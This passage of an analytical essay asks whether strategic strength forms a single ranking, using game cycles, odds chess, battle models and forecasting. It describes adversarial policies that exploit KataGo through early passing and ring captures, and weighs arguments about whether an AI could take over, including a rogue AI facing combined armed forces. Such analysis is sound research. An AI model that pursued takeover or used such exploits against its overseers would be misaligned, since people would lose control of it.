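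The bulge can also appear for reasons unrelated to styles of play. When Czarnecki and colleagues added random noise to a table of pure Elo results, the clusters grew. They also built an artificial game in which each strategy's strength is drawn from a bell curve and each pairing gives one side a random advantage. This game also looks like a spinning top, because most strategies have middling strength and the gaps between them are small enough for the random advantages to outweigh. A narrow top may therefore only mean that few strategies are very strong.

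AlphaStar's agents are an even less typical sample. Each new agent trained to beat the earlier ones, so the training itself made the earliest agents likely to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that their result describes AlphaStar's league and may not apply to StarCraft II as a whole.

### Human games of chess and xiangqi

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, studied human games because people might play differently from programs that search to a fixed depth. They collected more than a billion game records from two chess websites. For the larger site, Lichess, they sampled 120,000 games from each month. They grouped players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and averaged the results of games between each pair of bands.

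The Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700 in every year from 2013 to 2020. Many players get stuck at this level, and Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that they face too many different counter-strategies to make progress. The Lichess test by Bertrand and colleagues found a clear order among players rated above 2200, which is consistent with this peak at lower ratings.

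In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used the same method on just over 10,000 human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the same shape.

The method has two weaknesses. Each rating band averages many players, which hides anyone who always loses to one particular style. And where two bands had never met, both studies filled in the result that Elo's formula predicts, and these predictions alone can't contain a cycle. The gaps are probably most common at the two ends of the scale, because very strong and very weak players are rare, and that is also where the hypothesis expects few cycles. The studies would be more convincing if they left the gaps empty.

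Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three versions of a xiangqi program that learned by playing against itself. Each version beat one of the others and lost to the other, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63% over at least 100 games per pair. The 54% result is weak evidence, because in 100 games between equal players, one chosen in advance would win 54 or more about a quarter of the time by luck.

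### Blotto, where the best plans still form cycles

In Blotto, two commanders divide their troops among several fronts without seeing each other's choice. The side with more troops on a front wins it, and the side that wins more fronts wins the game. Suppose there are three fronts and each side has six troops.

| Winner | Loser | Fronts won by each |
|---|---|---|
| (3,3,0) | (2,2,2) | 2–1 |
| (4,1,1) | (3,3,0) | 2–1 |
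| (2,2,2) | (4,1,1) | 2–1 |

None of these plans is foolish, and more practice wouldn't remove the cycle, because every placement of six units loses to some other placement of six. The opponent can give up the most heavily defended front and outnumber the player by one unit on each of the other two. Those two fronts hold at most four units between them, so six are always enough.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested Blotto with ten units and five fronts, which allows about 1,000 placements. The clusters kept growing towards the top. They attribute this to the fronts being interchangeable, so a player who wants to be unpredictable has to mix every rearrangement of a good plan. The clusters also seemed to keep growing in Kuhn poker, a version of poker with a three-card deck.

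Players can't see the opponent's placement in Blotto or the opponent's card in Kuhn poker. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and there is always some plan that no opponent can beat over two games with colours swapped, even if nobody knows what it is. Cycles have to disappear once players reach that level. Blotto with equal armies has no such plan. Hidden information doesn't always lead to a wide top, though, because StarCraft players can't see the whole map either, and AlphaStar's league still had the spinning-top shape.

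A large enough lead restores a clear order in Blotto. Suppose one side still has six units and the other has more:

| Larger army | Best it can do with one fixed placement |
|---|---|
| 7 units | Every placement loses to some placement of six |
| 8 units | (3,3,2) never loses, but (3,0,3) draws with it |
| 9 units | (3,3,3) beats every placement of six |

An army of nine units that places three on each of three fronts beats an army of six, even if the smaller army knows the plan in advance. To win a front, the smaller army needs four units there, which leaves at most two for the other two fronts, and it loses both. If it wins no front, it still loses at least one, because it can't match three units on all of them.

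How large a lead a side needs depends on the number of fronts. For large armies, a side needs about 50% more troops than its opponent to have a placement that can't lose when there are three fronts, and about 67% more when there are five. With many fronts, it needs almost twice as many troops as its opponent, because the weaker side can abandon nearly half the fronts and concentrate on the rest.

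Players of the Pokémon card game, like players of Blotto, commit to a plan, their deck, before they know whom they will face. Because the card game is popular and less artificial, it may be a fairer test of a hypothesis about games people enjoy. Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, analysed the 14 most common types of deck at tournaments in January and February 2026. Three of them formed a cycle: decks built around the character Dragapult beat one type of Charizard deck 64% of the time, that Charizard deck beat Gardevoir 56% of the time, and Gardevoir beat Dragapult 63% of the time.

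The equilibrium mixture contained seven of the 14 decks, so Nash clustering would put half the decks in the top cluster. The exact list is uncertain, because the mixture rarely contained the same set of decks when Ramos and Soria varied the win rates within their margins of error. However, three of the decks appeared in more than 96% of the runs. The data also mix strong and weak players, so they can't show whether the cycles shrink among experts.

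Dragapult was the most popular deck but won only about 47% of its games against the whole field. If everyone else had switched to that Charizard deck, Dragapult would have looked like the best choice. Hamilton and colleagues proved that Elo ratings likewise depend on who plays whom when a single rating per player can't account for all the results.

Cycles among plans don't have to produce cycles among players. A Blotto player who chooses plans at random in the right proportions can't lose on average to anyone, and two such players draw even on average. A rating could therefore work for players even though it would fail for plans, but only if players can change plans freely between games and keep their choices secret.

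### How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Go seems like a good candidate for a narrow top, because both players see the whole board and the best programs play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a program only to beat KataGo and let it use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's moves. Training it took 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

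Their first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule, the attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker, which learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones that the attacker could capture whole. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until just before it lost the stones.

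The second attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough for KataGo to play much better than the best humans. With ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of the time. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Because the three form a cycle, Nash clustering would put them in the same cluster.

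Wang and colleagues present this result as evidence against the claim that play becomes nearly transitive at high levels. Sampling by search depth can miss this trick, since a program that simply looks further ahead is unlikely to discover it. A Go expert on the team also learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server. The attacker itself did much worse against two other strong programs, winning 6% and 4% of its games.

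Perfect play has no such weakness, and KataGo lost less often when it searched more, so these results may reveal a flaw in KataGo and little about Go. But KataGo's record against humans had not exposed the problem. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it in this way.

The weakness was hard to fix. From December 2022, KataGo's developers added positions with the ring trick to its training. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version of KataGo that searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same version searching about 4,000 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a new attacker beat the December 2023 version 65% of the time at that search level, and 27% of the time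 when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes another attacker that doesn't use rings. It repeatedly gets KataGo to give away two stones, and it won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, though it did less well against deeper search. The same researchers tried three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped known attacks, but in their tests none withstood newly trained attackers.

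Training against a varied group of opponents may make a program less vulnerable. Li and colleagues trained their xiangqi program this way, choosing opponents according to a Nash equilibrium. An opponent trained to beat it won 8% of games, compared with 26% for one trained to beat a standard self-taught program. A better attacker might win more, so these figures are lower limits on how vulnerable the programs are.

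### Do world affairs resemble chess or Blotto?

One argument that real strategic competition resembles Blotto is that resources are limited. Troops on one border can't defend another, and money spent on ships can't be spent on computer chips. Governments make many of these choices in secret and can't reverse them quickly, since a fleet takes years to build. A rival that finds out where they have invested least can concentrate there. If two sides are nearly equal, any plan may lose to some response, and a rating based on past results would depend on which plans the two sides happened to use.

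World affairs also lack the pressures that are supposed to reduce rock-paper-scissors cycles among the strongest players. People choose games that reward practice and abandon those that don't, but nobody chose international politics for that reason. Chess players can learn from thousands of games against different styles, while a government may fight one major war in a generation, and its weaknesses can go unnoticed for as long as no one exploits them. Even the Go program KataGo, after playing an enormous number of games against itself, had a weakness that an amateur wouldn't have.

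One reason to compare real rivalry to chess is that rivals can see much of what the other side is doing. Large armies and data centres are hard to hide, and a government that spots a build-up can move reserves, find allies or negotiate before the fighting starts, whereas a Blotto player cannot change a placement once it is made. The Go attackers also trained against a copy of KataGo that never changed, an advantage real rivals rarely have, since nobody can replay a war against the same government thousands of times. An AI system is closer to KataGo's position if its rivals can obtain a copy of it.

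A large enough lead makes a clear order more likely under either comparison. This is probably why it is easy to rank a great power above a very small state but hard to rank two great powers. But the stronger side must be able to use its extra resources on every front, and the lead it needs grows with the number of fronts. In Blotto, a side with 50% more troops can defend three fronts against any attack, but a side defending dozens needs nearly twice as many troops as its rival. World affairs have many more than three fronts.

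## How much skill can make up for fewer resources

In Blotto with three fronts, an army of nine beats an army of six, however cleverly the smaller side places its troops. Skill matters more in other contests. A single scale of power works only if a given amount of skill makes up for the same amount of resources in every contest.

### From resources to a chance of winning

A contest function is a formula that turns two sides' strengths into each side's chance of winning. In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to study lobbying, A's chance against B is

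$$P = \frac{A^m}{A^m + B^m}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two sides' resources, and $m$ sets how much a lead in resources matters. If $m$ is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its resources. If $m$ is 1, a side with three times its rival's resources wins 75% of the time. If $m$ is 2, it wins 90% of the time, because 3² is 9 and 9/(9 + 1) is 0.9. If $m$ is very large, even a slight lead makes victory almost certain.

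Elo's formula is equivalent to the ratio form, which is the Bradley-Terry model when $m$ is 1. For any $m$, a side's rating is $400 \times m \times \log_{10}$ of its resources. When $m$ is 2, a three-to-one lead in resources adds 800 × 0.477, or about 382 points, and each doubling of resources adds about 241.

Economists also use a difference form, in which only the gap between the two sides matters:

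$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(A - B)}}$$

Suppose three army divisions beat one division 90% of the time. In the difference form, 102 divisions would also beat 100 divisions 90% of the time, because the lead is still two divisions. The ratio form with $m = 2$ gives the larger side a 51% chance. The difference form also gives a side with no divisions a 25% chance against a side with one. These results are odd for armies, but the form suits chess ratings, where a gap of 200 points is supposed to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale.

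Neither formula includes skill. The simplest way to add it is to let skill multiply resources, so that an army whose commander is twice as skilled counts as twice as large. In the ratio form, a side's rating is then the sum of a skill term and a resource term, so losing half its resources lowers its rating by the same number of points whatever its skill. A single scale of power would be easy to build if this assumption were true, and we can check it against battles and chess games.

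### Numbers against quality in battle

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out during the First World War how the number of soldiers trades off against their effectiveness. Suppose every soldier can aim at any enemy soldier. Let $a$ be the number of B's soldiers that each of A's soldiers puts out of action per hour, and $b$ the same for B. The two armies then shrink at these rates:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = -aA \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -bB$$

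While they fight, the quantity $aA^2 - bB^2$ stays constant. If it starts above zero, A still has soldiers when B has none. An army's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, hence the name "square law". Troops outnumbered two to one must be four times as effective to break even. Numbers are squared because a larger army both does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more people.

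Lanchester's linear law applies when extra soldiers can't all join the fight, as in a series of duels, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. A side's strength is then its effectiveness multiplied by its numbers, so troops who are twice as effective match an enemy twice as numerous.

How much a good plan helps also depends on which law applies. Suppose 1,500 soldiers face 2,000 equally good ones. In a single battle they lose under either law. But if their commander can fight the enemy in two separate groups of 1,000, one after the other, the square law leaves about 1,118 of them after the first fight and 500 after the second, so the smaller army wins. Splitting the enemy doesn't bring victory under the linear law, because only 500 soldiers survive the first fight and they lose to the second group.

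The best-known evidence for the square law comes from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945, where about 73,000 Americans landed against roughly 21,500 Japanese troops. In 1954, J. H. Engel showed that the law could very closely reproduce the daily number of Americans still fighting. In Engel's fit, each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American. Under the square law, this multiplies the defenders' effective numbers by the square root of five, a little over two, making them equivalent to about 49,000 Americans, too few to win. However, Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese side and chose both rates of loss to match this one battle. The defenders also fought from bunkers and tunnels, so the factor of five reflects their position as well as their skill.

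Lanchester's equations do less well against records with daily figures for both sides. In 2004 Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes fitted several versions of the equations to the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes. None of the standard laws fitted well, and very different versions fitted about equally badly. So even for battles with daily records, we don't know whether an army half the size needs soldiers twice as good or four times as good.

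### An amateur against Stockfish

Chess allows a cleaner measurement because a stronger player can give a weaker one odds, which means starting without some pieces. This sets a gap in skill, measured by the players' ratings, against a gap in resources, measured by the missing pieces.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried this against Stockfish 14, a chess program with an estimated rating of 3,549. An online calculator put titotal's rating at about 1,100, so Elo's formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million with all the pieces on the board.

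| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's wins | Rating needed to do as well against full Stockfish | Stockfish's effective rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 2% | 2,870 | 1,780 |
| Two bishops | about 50% | 3,550 | 1,100 |
| Queen | about 90% | 3,930 | 720 |

The figures in the last two columns come from applying Elo's formula to the win rates. For rook odds, titotal gives an equivalent rating of 2,750, but a 2% win rate implies that a player is 676 points weaker than the opponent, which puts the equivalent rating at about 2,870. The samples are small. The rook figure comes from one win in about 50 games and the queen figure from ten games, and titotal describes only four games at two-bishop odds.

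titotal won by swapping pieces. In the usual scoring, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Stockfish without its queen starts with 30 points against 39, so titotal has 30% more. Once both sides have lost all their bishops and knights, the count is 27 against 18, and the lead has grown to 50%. An even exchange helps the larger army, as it does under Lanchester's square law.

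The point values predict the results poorly, though. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, yet titotal won 2% of games with an extra rook and 50% with two extra bishops. According to titotal, a rook stays in the corner until late in the game, so Stockfish played the opening with effectively equal forces, and titotal had lost most of the lead by the time the extra rook could join in.

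Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has spent decades on chess programs, has noticed something more damaging to a fixed exchange rate. In remarks that titotal quotes, Kaufman says a knight is worth around 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is close to international master level, a title that usually takes a rating of 2,400. Among weaker players it is worth much less:

| Player giving up a knight | Opponent who makes it an even game | Value of the knight |
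|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 points |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 points |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 points |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 points |

Kaufman estimates that starting with an extra knight is worth perhaps 50 points for typical eight-year-olds. Weak players lose pieces by accident so often that the extra knight rarely decides the game. If skill simply multiplied resources, the right-hand column would show the same number in every row.

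Kaufman's figures also make titotal's results look surprisingly good. An advantage of one knight raises an 1,100-rated player to 1,400, a second knight to 1,800, a third to 2,400 and a fourth to about 3,400, which is still below Stockfish. If handicaps added up this way, titotal would have needed an advantage of more than four knights to break even, but two bishops were enough. Handicaps may not add up this way. Stockfish may also have played badly because it wasn't built to start a game with pieces missing.

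### Training an engine to play without pieces

A chess engine normally chooses moves by calculating what happens if its opponent replies well. When it starts without a queen, it therefore scores every move as losing, and those scores give it little reason to choose a position full of traps over one where the opponent can win easily.

Volunteers tried to change this with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns in the same way as DeepMind's AlphaZero. They began with ordinary Leela networks and a setting called contempt, which makes the engine expect weaker play from its opponent. Then they trained new networks on games in which Leela started without a piece against programs that imitate human players. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, each network trained on between 100,000 and 500,000 games.

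Two matches show how much the training mattered. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that the grandmaster David Navara, playing with an extra knight, beat the first version 7–3 in March 2024. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating as Navara, lost 9½–4½ to a specially trained network at the same odds. By Elo's formula, those scores imply an improvement of about 280 points. The margin of error is wide because the matches lasted only 10 and 14 games, but other results also suggest an improvement. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports that the trained network won 14 games, drew two and lost two against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. An older engine, Komodo Dragon, had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten in its three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

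The engine's way of looking ahead needed changing too. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, had Leela play a fixed opponent at queen odds and varied how many positions it examined before each move:

| Positions examined | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, searching longer eventually made Leela play worse. A deeper search finds better replies for the opponent, including ones a human would miss, so Leela rejects its best traps. Joshi's version stops improving the opponent's replies after a small number of positions but keeps improving Leela's own moves. Joshi reports that the change added about 150 points against humans online.

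Playing without a knight or queen was the same handicap throughout this period, but the number of rating points it took off the engine's strength changed with whether anyone had prepared the engine for a game it was supposed to lose. Strength in ordinary chess didn't measure how well an engine could play with a piece missing, because Leela was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess when Navara beat it.

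### Results by handicap, rating and thinking time

By December 2025, the Leela odds bots had played more than a million games on Lichess. The results below come from matches and from games against strong players. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

The knight-odds scores and the one-minute games are from a forum thread, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). The rook-odds results are from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), and the queen-odds blitz match is from another thread, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Restrepo, 2025).

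| Leela plays without | Human's time | Opponents | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | 9 | 94% |
| Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin, rated 2,473 | 8 | 44% |
| Rook | mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | World top-50 grandmasters, average 2,714 | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Club players to masters, average 2,166 | 31 | 71% |
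| Queen | 3 minutes | Jaan Ehlvest, rated 2,532 | 4 | 75% |
| Queen | 1 minute | Players above 3,000 on Lichess's one-minute scale | 446 | 81% |

The ratings in the last row cannot be compared with the others because Lichess's one-minute ratings are much higher than FIDE's. Ehlvest, once ranked fifth in the world, blamed the loss mainly on moving faster than he needed to.

Leela performs worse when its opponents have more time to think. At rook odds, it performed like a 2,909 player in blitz and like a 2,321 player in the slow games in Jerusalem, where it still moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 opponents at once. The Leela Chess Zero project puts the effect of the time limit at about 600 points. Some of that gap probably comes from the difference in opponents. Leela's play is based on the assumption that anyone receiving a rook is strong enough to score 50%, so it often allows an early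 draw when the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept. Against the titled players in Jerusalem it performed at 2,417, which cuts the gap to about 490.

A larger handicap does hurt the stronger player more, but not by as much as players expect. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match to the chess engine Leela 14–2 with an extra knight and another 9½–4½ with an extra rook. By Elo's formula, giving up a rook instead of a knight lowered Leela's performance by roughly 210 points, although its hardware had improved between the two matches and Nakamura moved first in eight of the 14 rook games.

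Odds chess also ranks human players slightly differently from ordinary ratings, because players who have learned how to use a large lead do better than their ratings suggest. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could win a 30-game series against a Leela bot that gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2,700 in blitz, succeeded, with a total score of 20–14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25–32, far better than several grandmasters, although he holds the lower title of international master. Xiong said that playing many one-minute games against the queen-odds bots had been useful practice.

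Results from casual games need more caution than results from matches. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts thousands of online games by handicap, time limit and human rating, and its author thinks the win rates overstate Leela's strength, perhaps by a couple of hundred rating points. People who start winning tend to stop or switch to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing play on. Leela moves quickly, and its opponents may copy its pace. The games don't affect anyone's rating, so players may also resign early and start again. One user, who played more than a thousand games, caused a spike in the results for players rated between 1,400 and 1,499.

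The Jerusalem tournament avoided most of these problems by offering prize money and having the players sit together in a chess club. Leela may still have done better than the figures show, because 12 of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

### Was the old forecast wrong?

Before these bots existed, people had to guess how well a superhuman engine would play with fewer pieces. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a long essay on AI forecasting, made one such guess, which its authors republished in *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* The essay rated AlphaZero at about 3,500 and used an estimate by Kaufman that a pawn is worth about 200 points. On that basis, AlphaZero without its queen would play at about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should reliably crush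 it.

This was badly wrong for fast games. By late 2024, Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put the queen-odds bot's rating between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on the time limit, and the bot has improved since then. According to the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, players below FIDE Master level (usually a rating of 2,300) generally can't win a blitz match against it, even with an extra queen.

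The forecast may have been close for slow games. In a post after Jerusalem, Leela Chess Zero estimated that an even match would need an opponent rated about 2,600 at knight odds, 2,400 at rook odds and 2,000 if Leela gave up two knights. The same post values a knight at about 3 pawns in the starting position, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. If two knights count as 6, the break-even rating falls by 200 points for each extra pawn of material. If that continues, queen odds would be fair for a player rated about 1,600. This is only an extrapolation, and the piece values come partly from the same games, so some agreement was expected. But it fits the experience of Kaufman, who at 78 usually loses to the queen-odds bot in blitz and usually wins when there is more time.

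Even with fixed rules and millions of games, chess has no single rate for converting material into rating points. In titotal's games, each point of missing material was worth between 300 and 400 rating points. The forecast assumed 200, and the 2024 Leela post used about 70 as a rule of thumb for comparing its different handicaps. These figures cover different ranges of material and different opponents. A rate for money, soldiers or computing power would have to hold across far more varied contests.

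### How far the lesson carries over

titotal lists several ways in which the real world should favour the more intelligent side more than chess does. Nobody in chess can hide a piece or build up forces in secret. No piece ever changes sides, and neither player can bring in an ally or invent a better weapon. A government or AI system that plans well could use all of these, and would need less material than an engine does to overcome the same disadvantage.

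The most important thing odds chess leaves out may be growth. A chess army can only shrink, except when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes a new piece. A firm with a good strategy and little money can avoid its largest rival for years, earn profits and hire people, and then compete on equal terms. Its eventual victory may seem to come from greater resources when it was the result of greater skill earlier. Odds chess can't measure that, because the handicap is set before the first move and the fight starts at once.

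Odds chess also overstates how much skill can make up for fewer resources in other ways. A chess player can win by trapping the king, however few pieces are left, while a country rarely loses a war because of a single oversight. Leela, like the programs that beat KataGo, also had far more practice against its opponents' style of play than real rivals get. Its best results come when humans have only a few minutes to think. A rival with months to respond is more like the players in Jerusalem, who started with an extra rook and won five, drew eight and lost 18 of their 31 games.

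Resource gaps outside chess can also be much wider than a queen, which is less than a quarter of a side's starting material. For example, titotal points out that a rogue AI caught early might face the world's combined armed forces while still depending on humans for electricity. For a gap that wide, chess suggests only that some handicaps are too large for any player to overcome, since Stockfish with only its king would lose to almost anyone who knows how to give checkmate.

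## How far luck limits the gains from better strategy

Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so a much better player wins almost every game. In a contest with more luck, the same gap in skill affects the results less, so the ratings lie closer together. Even if strategists in world politics could be clearly ranked by skill, the best might have only a modest edge over an average one.

### How chance shortens a scale

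Suppose the best player of some game beats a novice only 70% of the time. Elo's formula converts those odds into a gap of 400 × log₁₀(70/30), or about 147 points, and the ratings of everyone between the novice and the champion must fall within it. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts a chess beginner at around 1,000, a strong club player at 1,800, the human record at 2,882 and the best programs above 3,600. The gap between the chess beginner and the best programs is almost 18 times as large as the gap in the first game.

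A 70% limit on the better player's win rate could arise if a coin toss decided 60% of games and the better player won all the others. The better player would then win 40% of games on merit and another 30% by luck, whatever the gap in skill. This kind of luck also breaks Elo's assumption that rating gaps add up. If three players had a clear order, each would beat every lower-ranked player 70% of the time. Their Elo ratings would put neighbours 100 points apart, which implies a 64% win rate between neighbours and 76% for the top player against the bottom one.

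In most games of chance, players can reduce the effect of luck by playing longer. The First Internet Backgammon Server uses a version of Elo's formula in which the effect of a rating gap grows with the square root of the match length. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands, by an average of 14.7 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. The poker rows below assume that results vary by about 15 big blinds a hand, which is typical for two-player games without a betting limit.

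| Contest | Better side's chance of finishing ahead | Equivalent gap in chess ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: strong club player against beginner, one game | 99% | 800 |
| Backgammon: 500-point lead on the server's scale, match to 1 point | 64% | 100 |
| Backgammon: the same two players, match to 25 points | 95% | 500 |
| Poker: Libratus against professionals, 100 hands | 54% | 27 |
| Poker: the same players, 10,000 hands | 84% | 280 |

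The rows compare different kinds of opponents, so they can't be used to rank the three games by luck. They do show that the length of a scale depends on what counts as one contest. Skill might hardly show in a single crisis but decide the result of a fifty-year rivalry, so anyone rating governments would have to choose which of the two to count as a contest.

A scale can also be short because people can learn to play the game perfectly. Two careful players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superhuman program would do no better against a careful adult than another careful adult would.

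### The argument that long-term strategy gains little

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that the gains from better long-term strategy are limited in the real world too. They expect AI to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and at least parts of scientific discovery, but doubt that it would have much of an advantage over people in running a company or a country.

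They start by distinguishing short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge or writing a piece of software is a short-term goal, because people can judge the finished work on its merits. Maximising a country's growth over a generation is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess a plan for it with confidence before carrying it out.

Long-term plans depend on predictions, which become less accurate further into the future. Large computer models beat simple rules at forecasting the weather several days ahead, but far enough ahead they do no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expect the same of economies and politics, where outcomes depend on many people who are hard to predict. Past that point, extra intelligence doesn't help, and an elaborate plan with many contingencies is worth little if events soon diverge from all of them.

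Barak and Edelman also think people usually overlook that an AI system that tried to take over would face humans with AI tools of their own. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect the second firm to have at most a small advantage.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to conscripts. Men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average and economists about 1.0. Chief executives of large firms scored 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

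They add that long-term strategy is hard to train. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of failure, a system that acts at random completes a ten-step plan 35% of the time and a 100-step plan about once in 38,000 attempts. Unlike a chess program, a company can't go back to an earlier point and try something else.

### Replies to the argument

The Swedish scores are weak evidence. In the same data, chief executives of firms with 10 to 24 employees scored only 0.4 standard deviations above average, so the scores rise with the size of the firm. The averages also show who gets the top jobs rather than who would do them best, and getting those jobs depends on ambition and connections. Barak and Edelman answer that firms pay chief executives so much that they would already have hired cleverer ones if that helped. Even so, differences among people can't show what a system far outside the human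 range would achieve.

The training problem has turned out smaller than they expected. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model and reinforcement learning, or training by reward, had achieved little outside games. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models that carry out long programming tasks.

Two readers raised other objections in comments under the essay. One pointed out that an AI system needs only one long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. That follows, but the system would also have to recognise the plan in advance, and Barak and Edelman doubt that it could. The other reader rejected their division between occupations, arguing that mathematicians can pursue a programme for decades, as with the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, while many chief executives look no further than the next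 quarter. If that is right, an AI system that excels at science may already need some of the long-term skill that Barak and Edelman treat as separate.

Strategists can also succeed without predicting far ahead. A firm that forecasts the next month slightly better than its rivals can revise its plan each month. Spare cash and reliable allies also help, because they are useful in almost any future.

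These small advantages can accumulate, which is the main reply to the argument from chaos. Suppose two sides face 101 independent decisions of equal weight, and the better strategist has a 55% chance of winning each. The better strategist then wins an average of 55.55 decisions, with a standard deviation of about 5, and has about an 84% chance of winning a majority. An advantage of 35 Elo points on each decision becomes one of about 290 points on the whole contest. The chance of winning a majority is 63% with 11 decisions and more than 99.9% with 1,001.

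Real decisions are rarely so independent. A government that misjudges a rival's willingness to fight will get its budget, deployments and diplomacy all wrong. If the 101 decisions fall into five roughly equal groups, and the decisions in each group succeed or fail together, the better side's chance falls from 84% to 59%. If all the decisions depend on one judgement, that chance is back to 55%.

The most important decisions are also few and hard to reverse, and a government going to war can't always limit its risk to a small share of what it has. The size of the stake matters even with favorable odds. A gambler who wins even-money bets 55% of the time, but stakes everything each time, has about a one in 400 chance of surviving ten bets. If the same gambler staked a tenth of their money each time, they would typically multiply the original sum about 150 times over 1,000 bets.

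Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, come much closer to the favourable case. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a startup founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, a growth rate of a little over 5% a day. Small edges can compound this quickly when a trader makes many bets that settle soon, although a trader can't win more than the other traders are willing to stake.

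### AI against expert forecasters

Luck limits how well anyone can forecast, and the limit is easy to calculate. A common scoring method squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21 and someone who says 60% averages 0.22. Luck accounts for nearly all of both scores. But buying a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the event happens would earn 17% on average, so a tiny difference in scores can be worth a lot of money.

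AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions.

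Live contests avoid that problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, far too small a lead to distinguish from chance. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of them still ranked above every individual AI system. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in another Metaculus contest that summer, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, including first.

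Forecasting shows signs of a ceiling. ForecastBench includes questions on which forecasters see a prediction market's price before they answer. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August did worse than that price, and that none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The market may already reflect most of what anyone could know. But the correction makes small advantages hard to detect, and the profits on Kalshi suggest that some exist.

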